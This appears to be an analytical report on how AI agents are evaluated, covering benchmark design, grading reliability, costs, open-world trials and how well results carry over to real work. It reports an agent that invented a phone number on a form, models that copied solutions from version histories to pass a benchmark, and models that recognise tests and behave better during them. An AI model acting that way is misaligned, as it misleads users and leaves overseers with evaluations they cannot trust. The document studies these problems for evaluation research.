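- A program checks what it can calculate, such as whether each flat's monthly cost is correct and within the limit.
- A language model opens the web pages that the agent cites and checks whether they support its claims about rent and availability.
- A language model scores each part of the answer from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of poor, partial and full success, together with the findings of the other checks.

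At least three people agreed on the criteria for each task, including needs the user didn't mention but would reasonably expect the answer to meet. To pass, an answer had to score at least 85% overall, with no part below 3. The best agents, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, passed 54.5% of the tasks.

This pass rate depends heavily on the minimum score the designers chose. With a minimum of 75%, Opus 5.5 would pass 86% of the tasks, and with a minimum of 95% it would pass only 12%. The ranking of the agents hardly changes between minimum scores of 75% and 90%. *ShellBench* (2026), another test of everyday tasks, is stricter and requires an answer to meet every criterion.

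Agents lost many points on needs that users hadn't stated. One user planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term rental and asked for a quick look at the market. GPT-6 Sol mentioned that the property had to be legally eligible but never checked whether the local rules allowed such rentals. In other cases, an agent found the important fact but left it out of its answer. Among four of the strongest agents, this happened slightly more often than not looking into the need at all.

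More realistic tools made little difference. On 25 of the tasks, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32% both when it could only search the web and when it could operate a browser, with buttons, forms and settings.

### How reliable are the judges?

Huang and colleagues compared the language model's judgements with those of two people, using Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement). On whether a web page supported a claim, the model's average agreement with the two people was 0.71, compared with 0.81 between the people. On the quality of parts of an answer, agreement was 0.63 between the model and the people, and 0.64 between the people. The model was therefore about as good a judge of quality as another person, though the people often disagreed with each other.

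The people who scored quality saw the same findings about the cited pages as the model, so their agreement with it doesn't show that those findings were right. To test the findings, the researchers planted 472 errors in agents' answers, such as a changed price or a citation to the wrong page. The full grading system caught 91% of the errors, compared with 81% for a model that graded the whole answer with one prompt.

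It also wrongly flagged 12% of 120 unaltered claims. If these errors are independent, an answer with ten correct claims has about a 71% chance of having at least one wrongly flagged. This is a good reason for *EverydayBench* to pass the findings to the final judge instead of automatically failing an answer over one unsupported claim.

More detailed grading also lowered the scores. On the same 50 outputs, the average score was 61% with the single-prompt judge and 50% with the full grading system.

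Human grading also depends on who does it. When METR had people score solutions to the issues in its own software, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88% to 91% with each other, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes per solution, while contractors took 8.

### Answers that go out of date

An agent's correct answer about the live web can become wrong before anyone grades it. Huang and colleagues graded the same set of answers three times. The average score fell from 69.0% at first to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30 days, because prices, availability and other details on the cited pages had changed.

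The researchers ran three agents again a month later and graded the new answers promptly. Scores showed no general decline and the ranking stayed the same, so the agents had not become worse. A fair comparison therefore requires grading every agent's answers equally soon after the agent gives them.

Whether an outdated answer should lose points depends on the task. Somebody booking a flat today doesn't need it to be available next month, but a company that plans to rely on a price list for a year needs the prices to stay accurate. Saving a copy of each page when the agent cites it would let graders tell whether a claim was wrong from the start or became wrong later.

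### Obstacles unrelated to ability

An agent can fail a real task because of incidental features that have little to do with the ability being tested. A lower score on a realistic test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is weaker than its other scores suggest.

SWE-Bench Pro was designed to have longer and more realistic programming tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI stopped recommending it because many of its tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI traces many of the faults to the tasks' origin in real projects, where contributors and maintainers often settle details in long discussions, so the issue, the final code and the tests don't always match.

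SWE-bench Verified has similar faults. OpenAI describes a case in which a programmer fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once. The task description mentions only one, but the tests check all three, so agents often fix the bug they know about and still fail. Real instructions are often incomplete too, but a programmer at work can ask what else needs fixing. Because agents can't ask during this test, their failures are weak evidence of how they would handle vague instructions in practice.

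Taking tasks from real software projects can also inflate scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

Designers also have to decide which obstacles count against an agent. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, tells its judge to record a failure if a crash, a refused connection or a captcha (a test meant to keep out bots) prevents the agent from meeting a requirement. *EverydayBench* instead repeats any run that a timeout or technical error interrupts. The first rule is better for predicting whether a user will get a result, and the second for measuring how well an agent plans and researches. *EverydayBench* also adds an artificial obstacle by giving zero to any answer in the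 wrong file format, even if its content is good. This affected 33 of 462 runs by cheaper agents, but only one of 308 by four of the strongest.

Testing people under the same conditions helps to show whether a low score reflects difficult work or a faulty or unusually strict test. In METR's maintainer study, maintainers also reviewed human solutions that their own projects had already accepted. Without that comparison, the gap between the automatic tests and the maintainers would have appeared to be 35 points instead of 24. The maintainers were also strict with the human solutions, which accounts for the other 11 points.

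## What would a broader and longer test of agents need to include?

A broader test first needs a sampling frame, a list or record of real work from which to draw tasks. Adding tasks can't fix a poor frame, as the vaccination surveys showed. Recent benchmarks have used lists of occupations, records of what people ask AI assistants to do, and projects that clients paid freelancers to complete.

### Requests to AI assistants

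*ShellBench* derives 100 everyday tasks from about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants agreed to share. Its designers used software to group similar requests and kept the 250 largest groups. GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each group, rejected 17 groups as incoherent, and wrote a short scenario to represent each of the others. Developers then built the tasks from these scenarios. In the 90 tasks that a language model grades, the median workspace contains 188 files. According to *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), most tasks include a complication, such as outdated records or accounts with similar names.

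The December results cover 84,600 runs across 19 models and five scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its runs, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three runs, but only 48.8% in all three. Some of this inconsistency may come from the grader, because it judged each run only once.

Scores can depend heavily on whether agents must list the files that support their answer. In a task about choosing a restaurant, agents picked the right one in 828 of 846 runs but passed only 220. The user had also asked which files supported the choice, and 518 runs failed only because the answer left out some of them. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

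A sampling frame built from records of user requests has the advantage that people wanted the work done. But people mostly ask for what they expect an assistant to manage, and keeping only the largest groups of requests leaves out unusual ones. The frame also favours short tasks. A month spent planning a wedding with an assistant appears in the records as many separate requests, and the typical *ShellBench* request is only 43 words long.

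The designers tried out draft tasks on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 and considered difficulty when choosing which to keep, so the pass rate doesn't estimate how often agents succeed at ordinary requests. GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, including its own. People agreed with 89.9% of its judgements in a sample, but nobody has checked its verdicts on whole tasks.

### Lists of occupations

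OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that contribute a lot to US GDP. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The result is usually a finished document or file, so the benchmark gives little evidence of how well models do work that consists mainly of dealing with people.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) included a broader range of work in Agents' Last Exam. They started from O\*NET and the related federal classification of jobs, left out fields whose core work isn't digital, and sorted the rest into 55 sub-industries. By their count, GDPval covers 16 of these. Experts submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks, but 323 still await a final check, and only 150 are public.

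Each task needs a result that a program can check, or at least one that a grader can judge with narrow yes-or-no questions. This requirement changes what the tasks measure. For example, Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no checkable answer, but they would accept a request to reproduce an existing game because a program can compare the copy with the original. Both tasks belong to the same occupation, but only the rejected one requires the agent to decide what makes a good game.

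The current public version has 122 tasks. Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark, published a leaderboard in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the leaders is uncertain. Some fields are also thinly covered. Law and education have only two tasks each, compared with 19 each for business, computing and health.

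The best agent in the original paper completed 24.0% of the tasks. Newer models account for only part of the improvement since then. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists Opus 5.5 at 38.2% on an earlier set of 147 tasks, with the same scaffold and effort setting, so changing the task set seems to have added about five points to that model's score.

These tasks would take a person a long time, but each agent works alone, from one description, in an environment that starts in a fixed state. The Opus 5.5 runs on the 147 tasks averaged about 75 minutes.

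### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index contains about 250 projects from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. People judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, introduced the index in October 2025 and reported that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. A new test therefore needs tasks well beyond what today's agents can do, or it may be out of date within a year or two.

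Payment is good evidence that somebody valued the work. But clients mostly hire freelancers for work they can describe to a stranger and receive as a finished product. Tests built from freelance jobs therefore leave out work that depends on knowing a company well, such as deciding which of two departments should give up part of its budget. They also leave out continuing responsibilities, where the same person has to deal with the results of their earlier decisions.

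### Does the choice of frame matter?

Two models have results on benchmarks built from all three frames:

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ShellBench*, highest effort tested | Requests to assistants | 52.9% | 64.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Occupations | 43.4% | 42.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | about 21% | about 21% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are about equal on professional projects, but GPT-6 Astra is 11 points ahead on everyday requests. The sampling frame may not be the cause, because the scaffolds, effort settings and grading rules also differ. In one recorded run of the restaurant task, for example, Opus 5.5 failed because it didn't name two required files. Still, a buyer who saw only one of these benchmarks could reach a different conclusion about the two models than a buyer who saw only the other.

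Some researchers reject the goal of covering the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, because the most advanced models will be worth their price in only a few fields. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design and cybersecurity. This is sensible for tracking the best models in the most profitable work, but the results can't support a claim about agents in government or real estate, which the benchmark deliberately omits.

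An organisation that only wants to know how well agents would do its own work can test them on a sample of that work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. That result is directly relevant to Epoch AI but much less so to a hospital.

To support a claim about office work in general, designers could use a list of occupations to decide how many tasks each field gets, then choose those tasks at random from records of completed projects in that field. The records should cover whole projects, including the messages, corrections and abandoned drafts, because single requests or finished files leave out most of what makes a long project hard to keep coherent.

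### Conditions that test coherence

Length alone doesn't make a task a good test of coherence. Suppose that an agent runs a company's expenses for a simulated three months. The designers could include eight conditions that make it harder to stay consistent:

| Condition | Example | What to score during the run | What to score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent stages | Approved claims determine the monthly totals, which determine the budget | Whether each stage is right, given the earlier results | Whether the final budget is right |
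| Delayed feedback | The bank reports a failed payment two weeks later | How many steps pass between a mistake and its repair | How many mistakes remain |
| Changed instructions | The limit for hotels drops in week six | The share of later claims handled under the new limit | Whether each claim follows the limit for its date |
| Interruptions | A director needs an urgent figure while the agent is processing claims | Whether the agent returns to the right claim | How many claims it skipped or paid twice |
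| Memory across sessions | Each week starts a new session, with only saved files and notes | Which facts the agent forgets or has to ask for again | Whether similar claims got the same decision in different weeks |
| Other people | Only the employee knows why a receipt is missing | Whether the agent asks when it needs to, and only then | Whether the staff can use the results without more work |
| Permissions | The agent may approve claims of up to $500 | Every action beyond its authority, even a harmless one | Which payments lack a valid approval |
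| Irreversible acts | The agent sends money to a foreign account | Whether it checks the details before paying | How much money the company can't recover |

Several existing tests include one of these conditions. According to *ShellBench*, Gaia2 runs scenarios on a simulated phone whose contents change while the agent works, OpenAgentSafety includes simulated colleagues, and HANDBOOK.md checks whether agents follow standing policies. Snorkel AI also lists SlopCode Bench, where software requirements change, and Continual Learning Bench, where agents face a sequence of related tasks. A test of long work would need to combine these conditions, as real projects do. For example, an agent may remember a policy and respond well to a correction in one session, but forget the correction when the next session starts.

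When the stages of a task depend on each other, scoring needs to separate new errors from the effects of earlier ones. If an agent uses the wrong exchange rate in March, its totals for April and May will be wrong too, even if it makes no further mistakes. Mathematics examiners give marks for later steps that follow correctly from an earlier wrong answer. A grading program could likewise compare each total with both the true figure and the one implied by the agent's earlier results. The two comparisons would show how much of the failure comes from one lasting error and how much from new ones. HandsOffBench found that agents did worse on the same subtasks inside a full project, but could not separate these two causes.

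Scores taken during the run matter most for permissions and irreversible acts, because a careless action can still turn out well. An agent might pay $5,000 without checking the account number, and the number might be right by luck. In *ShellBench*, 11.2% of the runs that met every requirement for correct work failed at least one safety requirement. The true figure may be lower, because human reviewers confirmed only 10 of 17 safety failures in a sample. Some of the safety requirements cover omissions, such as failing to allow for a school pickup in a plan.

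The scoring must not help the agent. If a grader asked the agent about its current goal every simulated week, the question would remind the agent of that goal and might prevent the drift it was supposed to detect. It is safer to save copies of the agent's files, messages and payments and examine them later.

Designers need to be able to switch each condition on and off to find out which one causes trouble. Eight conditions give 2⁸ = 256 possible versions of each task, far too many to run. A fractional factorial design, a standard method from industrial experiments, needs only 16. Each condition is present in eight of them, and each pair of conditions occurs together in four. The effect of interruptions, for example, is the average result of the eight versions with interruptions minus the average of the eight without.

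With 20 tasks and one run per version, this takes 320 runs. Half of them include any given condition, so the standard error that comes from variation between runs is at most:

√(0.25/160 + 0.25/160) ≈ 5.6 percentage points

The method could therefore detect a condition that lowers success by 15 points, but not one that lowers it by five. It also assumes that combinations of three or more conditions have little extra effect.

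### A worked design

If the designers of a broad and long test choose, for example, six domains, four length bands and three levels of human contact, the test has 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations. At the lowest level of contact, the agent has only written instructions. At the middle level, it can question one person, and at the highest, several people send corrections and do part of the work. With four tasks for each combination, the suite has 288 tasks, or 72 per length band.

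Three agents attempt every task five times, and two people complete each task to provide a baseline. People cost $60 an hour. An agent's run costs $1 for each hour a person would need to complete the task.

The price for agents is a rough assumption. A run on *ShellBench* costs about $1.10 in tokens with GPT-6 Astra and about $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol. For the 147-task version of Agents' Last Exam, Snorkel AI estimates a total of $1,340 for Opus 5.5 (about $9 per task) and $318 for GPT-6 Sol (about $2 per task). Runs that last for days can cost far more.

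| Typical length for a person | Agent runs | Human baselines | Total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1,080 | $8,640 | $9,720 | 0.6% |
| 5 hours | $5,400 | $43,200 | $48,600 | 3.2% |
| 25 hours | $27,000 | $216,000 | $243,000 | 16.0% |
| 125 hours | $135,000 | $1,080,000 | $1,215,000 | 80.1% |

The whole test costs about $1.5 million, and the longest band accounts for four fifths of that. The shares would be the same at any hourly price, because both kinds of cost rise in proportion to task length and the tasks in each band are five times as long as those in the band before. The total excludes the work of building the tasks, reading the logs and grading results that need human judgement. This work would also cost the most in the longest band.

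Even this budget doesn't give precise results for every cell. If results vary as much as GPT-5's did in METR's data, the standard error for one agent is about 5 points across the longest band, 12 points for one domain in that band, and 21 points for a single cell. The test could show that an agent does much worse on three-week tasks than on one-hour tasks, but not whether it handles three-week legal tasks with constant human contact better than similar tasks in finance.

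The easiest way to save money is to collect fewer human baselines. If the designers timed people on a random 24 of the 72 longest tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, they would save $720,000, nearly half of the total, but they would know less about how long the other 48 tasks take and whether people can do them. Running each agent once instead of five times on the longest tasks would save $108,000 and raise the standard error on those tasks only from 5.0 to 5.9 points, but the designers could no longer measure how consistently each agent performs on them.

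Designers could also move tasks to the cheaper bands. To get the most precise average across the four bands, the number of tasks in each should be proportional to 1/√(cost per task), assuming results are equally variable in every band. The same $1.5 million would then pay for about 579 tasks of one hour, 259 of five hours, 116 of 25 hours and 52 of 125 hours. The standard error of the average would fall by 22%, but the result for the longest tasks would become less precise. This would not suit anyone who mainly wants to know about long tasks, since good evidence about one-hour tasks already exists.

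Real human contact would add another large cost. In the longest band, 360 runs have the highest level of contact. If real colleagues spent a tenth of the task's length on each of these runs, their time would cost $270,000, twice the cost of all the agent runs in that band. Simulated colleagues are much cheaper, but the choice of simulator can change the score. A compromise would be to use real people for a random subset of the runs and check whether the results match those with simulated colleagues.

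### Open-world evaluation

A small number of long trials can replace some of this expense with close study. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe an approach in which researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and judge it mainly by reading its logs. They classify evaluations on five dimensions:

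- Openness: whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms.
- Complexity and duration: whether the task has many dependent steps and would take a person days or weeks.
- Number of tasks: whether there are few enough to study closely.
- Human intervention: whether people may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test.
- Method of evaluation: whether the conclusion rests mainly on the logs or on a single score.

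No single dimension decides whether Kapoor and colleagues include a piece of work. They include Anthropic's experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler, even though it took place in a sandbox, because it was a single long task that people studied in detail. They don't automatically include work in which agents searched the Firefox browser for security flaws. That work had real consequences, but its main purpose was to fix the flaws rather than to find out what the agents could do.

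They argue, in part, that benchmarks can overstate ability because developers can train models on similar tasks and benchmarks leave out much of the messiness of real work.

But benchmarks can also understate what agents can do. The C compiler cost about $20,000, and few researchers could afford to repeat such an experiment hundreds of times, so most benchmarks give agents small budgets and shorter tasks. In a large suite, it is also impractical for a person to step in whenever an agent meets a captcha or a broken connection. Benchmarks usually report average performance, while a government preparing for new abilities may need to know the best an agent can achieve under good conditions.

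That last point depends on who is asking. A company that wants agents to handle its expenses needs to know how well they usually do and how badly they can fail. The best result from many expensive attempts is of little use to it.

### Publishing an app

For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They were mainly interested in the work around the programming, such as handling certificates, writing a privacy policy, filling in forms and waiting for Apple's review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold called OpenClaw, and had its own virtual Mac, email address and developer account. The researchers spent about eight hours on setup and did two practice runs that stopped before submission.

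In about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being told to, it handed these checks to subagents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

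People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or technical faults. The other intervention was avoidable, because the agent had asked for help finding login details it had received earlier. It then found a stored key and carried on.

The logs also showed that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which the final result would not have revealed. The researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its picture in the store had visible formatting errors, so approval was a weak test of quality.

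The trial shows that an agent could get through a real bureaucratic process almost alone in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about whether an agent can stay coherent over a long project, because the ten days contained less than an hour of productive work and a great deal of waiting. Apple also raised no serious objections, so the agent never had to revise its app after a rejection. However, the agent did lose login details, a memory failure that a 45-minute test might have missed.

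Even the count of interventions depends on how "agent" is defined. Kapoor and colleagues treated a crash of OpenClaw as an infrastructure fault, which they acknowledge was a judgement call. But if an agent is a model together with its scaffold, the crash was a failure of the agent. Under either definition, someone relying on the agent would have had to restart it.

The group plans further trials on AI research, AI governance, complex software and physical tasks.

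### Wide suites or single long trials?

A single success proves that a task is possible for an agent, even if its average benchmark score is low, but it is very little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time would still pass a single trial one time in 20, so one success rules out only rates below 5% at 95% confidence. Ten successes in ten independent trials would raise this limit to 74%, but ten trials of a task like the iPhone app would cost about $10,000.

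Single trials are also a poor way to compare agents, as Kapoor and colleagues accept. Suppose one agent would succeed 70% of the time and another 50%. If each makes one attempt, there is only a 35% chance that the better agent succeeds and the worse one fails. There is a 15% chance of the reverse and a 50% chance that they get the same result. A wide suite is much better for comparing agents because both can attempt the same tasks many times.

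Kapoor and colleagues list several other limits of their approach:

- Other researchers may be unable to repeat a trial exactly or compare it with a similar one.
- Judging the result can take an expert a lot of time.
- Logs may run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers can miss important behaviour.
- When people are allowed to help, it can be hard to tell how much the agent achieved by itself.
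- The internet changes, so a later agent may find information that an earlier one lacked, including a published account of the same trial.

Wide suites share some of these problems once their tasks become long. Human graders still need expertise, and nobody is likely to read all 1,080 logs from the longest band of the worked design. But a suite's designers can choose both tasks and logs at random. If a certain kind of failure occurs in 20% of runs, reading ten randomly chosen logs gives an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers who choose one striking project can't make this calculation, because they don't know how representative their project is.

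Long trials are more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test. Few designers would have written a check for invented phone numbers before seeing the App Store logs. Once they know about the problem, they can add tests for it to a suite, such as 50 varied tasks in which a form asks for a fact that only the user knows. If an agent asked the user in all 50, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of inventing answers on such tasks would be about 6%.

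## How well do test results predict what agents do in real use?

The most direct way to check a benchmark is to compare an agent's score with how often the same agent succeeds at real work. Companies rarely publish that success rate, but OpenAI did in September and November 2026 for tasks its own researchers had given to coding agents.

### What agents complete inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October, without anyone stepping in, the company's agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

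Success also varied greatly between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference code, which serves a trained model to its users.

The average success rate across such different tasks depends on which ones people delegate. With these two success rates, moving a tenth of all tasks from inference code to monitoring would raise the average by 5.4 points, even if no agent had improved. Researchers would have had to move 43% of all tasks this way to explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%. A shift that large seems unlikely, so better models probably account for part of the rise. But the mix of tasks did change, as The Rundown AI points out, and the overall figures don't show how much each change contributed.

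OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company measured task success between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could bias the success rate in either direction. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

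The September report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of these tasks unaided, the total success rate with or without help was more than 70%. Someone leaving an agent to work overnight needs the 35% figure, while the total is more relevant to a researcher who checks on it every half hour.

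Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, weighted by human working time. The company estimates that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The share isn't a success rate, because an agent could succeed at every task it received and still lead very little of the work.

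### Do benchmarks exaggerate by a factor of 33?

Naam argues from the internal data that METR's time horizons are badly misleading about real work. According to Naam, METR's chart implies 80% horizons 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

The long horizons in this comparison are extrapolated from models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index and converted into METR's unit. METR didn't measure them. For the strongest models on 1 September, this method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The factor of 33 is the fairer comparison because it matches the models on both sides.

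OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. The table shows what happens if METR's logistic curve passes through both rates for each month, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Fitted 50% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

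The result for October is close to Naam's figure, so the internal horizon is plausible. But the estimate is fragile because it relies on extending the fitted curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter group. The curve predicts 73% success on half-hour tasks. If OpenAI's agents actually completed 85% of them, the 80% horizon would be more than half an hour.

Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasts suggest. The 80% horizon in the table supports this, since it grew by only about 30% in seven months. But the 50% horizon, which is much closer in length to the measured tasks, grew by a factor of 2.6. It doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than the doubling every 131 days in METR's trend since 2023. Four success rates are too few to show which horizon better describes progress, especially since the mix of tasks changed.

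Naam's figure for Google comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and this check doesn't cover it.

Even if all the figures are right, they measure different things. METR designed its tasks to be solvable, with everything the agent needs in the environment. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in another team's system, or to get an unworkable idea to work. If one in five delegated tasks were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% success at any task length. Leaving those tasks out would raise the fitted 80% horizon for October from 16 to 44 minutes. But researchers probably avoid delegating some tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the internal success rate.

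The time estimates may matter more. METR bases task lengths on how long people new to a project need, whereas OpenAI may use how long an experienced employee needs. (The September report mentions only the time "a human" would take.) When METR tested this difference on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a 12-minute task there would count as 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to between two and seven.

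The definitions of success also differ, and OpenAI's internal measure is stricter in two ways. A program grades METR's tasks, and maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes automated tests. OpenAI's classifier uses evidence of how the task turned out, and the November figures count a task as a success only if nobody intervened.

The gap is also smaller between horizons measured at about the same time. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in March, at 1 hour 10 minutes, between five and six times the 13 minutes in the table for that month. OpenAI's researchers were using other models, so this ratio is only a rough guide too.

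Naam is therefore right that a company can't use METR's horizon to decide how long a task to give an agent. But the factor of 33 doesn't measure how much the benchmark overstates agents' ability, because much of it may come from timing different people on different tasks.

### Do better agents save people time?

Even an accurate success rate doesn't show how much time an agent saves. METR has tried to measure this directly in trials that randomly assign which tools people use.

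In the first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Those tools are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. But models from the same period were setting records on software benchmarks, so the trial is still a useful warning that high scores may not mean faster work in real use.

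METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker and colleagues concluded that its data were unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. If half of all developers saved 50% of their time with AI and the other half saved 10%, the average saving would be 30%. But if four fifths of the first group refused to take part, the average among the remaining developers would be 17%.

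METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it wasn't clear how much of their time each task took.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the newer models did speed developers up, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggested. Some participants had also kept some tasks out of the trial because they expected AI to help with them, though people can be wrong about how much time a tool saves.

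METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which every participant got an AI model, so nobody had a reason to refuse to take part. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

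METR's pilot is some of the most direct evidence that a stronger model helps people finish work sooner. But it covers a single task with an easily measured result, much like the tasks in benchmarks. It also compares only two models, so it doesn't show how much time either one saves over working without AI. And METR counted only active human time, which excludes any time an agent worked while its user was away.

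An agent can also improve a lot on a benchmark but speed up real work much less. Suppose a person's eight-hour task consists of five hours of programming that an agent could take over and three hours of decisions that it can't. Even if the agent did the programming instantly, the task would still take three hours, a speed-up of 2.7 times. Once the agent does all the programming, a longer time horizon saves no more time unless the agent's judgement also improves.

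### Companies that deploy agents without a benchmark

Data from other companies could show how well benchmark scores predict results in ordinary work, but many have no scores to compare. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into use or were running pilots with real users. Of these, 75% had no formal benchmark set and relied instead on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users.

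The researchers also surveyed practitioners and analysed 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, it would complete ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. A company can therefore get good results from an agent that would do badly on long benchmarks, as long as the agent only works alone for short stretches. Those results are little evidence that the agent could handle a project lasting weeks.

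A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better product either. Some of the teams kept old models running because newer ones broke their scaffolds and prompts. *AlphaEval* (2026), which built a benchmark of 94 tasks from companies' actual requirements, also surveyed 27 AI product companies. Of these, 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging them.

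Both samples are small, and neither represents companies in general. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their professional networks, collected the data between April and November 2025, and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents may also work alone for longer now. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October 2026. But running time doesn't measure the quality of their work, and several agents working side by side can produce a large total even if each works only briefly.

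### When a model suspects a test

Predicting harmful behaviour is harder than predicting success, because a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. This suspicion is called test recognition, or evaluation awareness. METR reported early in 2026 that AI systems typically recognise tests and deliberately behave better during them.

Let r be the share of situations in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of harmful acts when it does, and b its rate when it doesn't. Then:

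Overall rate of harmful acts = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model never acts harmfully when it suspects a test, but acts harmfully in 10% of other cases. If it suspects a test in 90% of staged scenarios, researchers will see harmful acts in only 1% of them. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, it will act harmfully in 9.5% of them. The rate in real use would be 9.5 times the rate in testing, even though the model follows the same rule in both.

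A test that finds no harmful behaviour is also weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. If a model does nothing harmful in 300 independent scenarios, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. But if it suspected a test in 270 of them, only the other 30 show how it behaves without that suspicion, and the limit based on those 30 is about 9.5%.

Researchers can't solve this just by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. A model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Mentions may also be most common in the scenarios with the strongest incentive to misbehave, in which case discarding those runs would leave mostly harmless scenarios in the sample.

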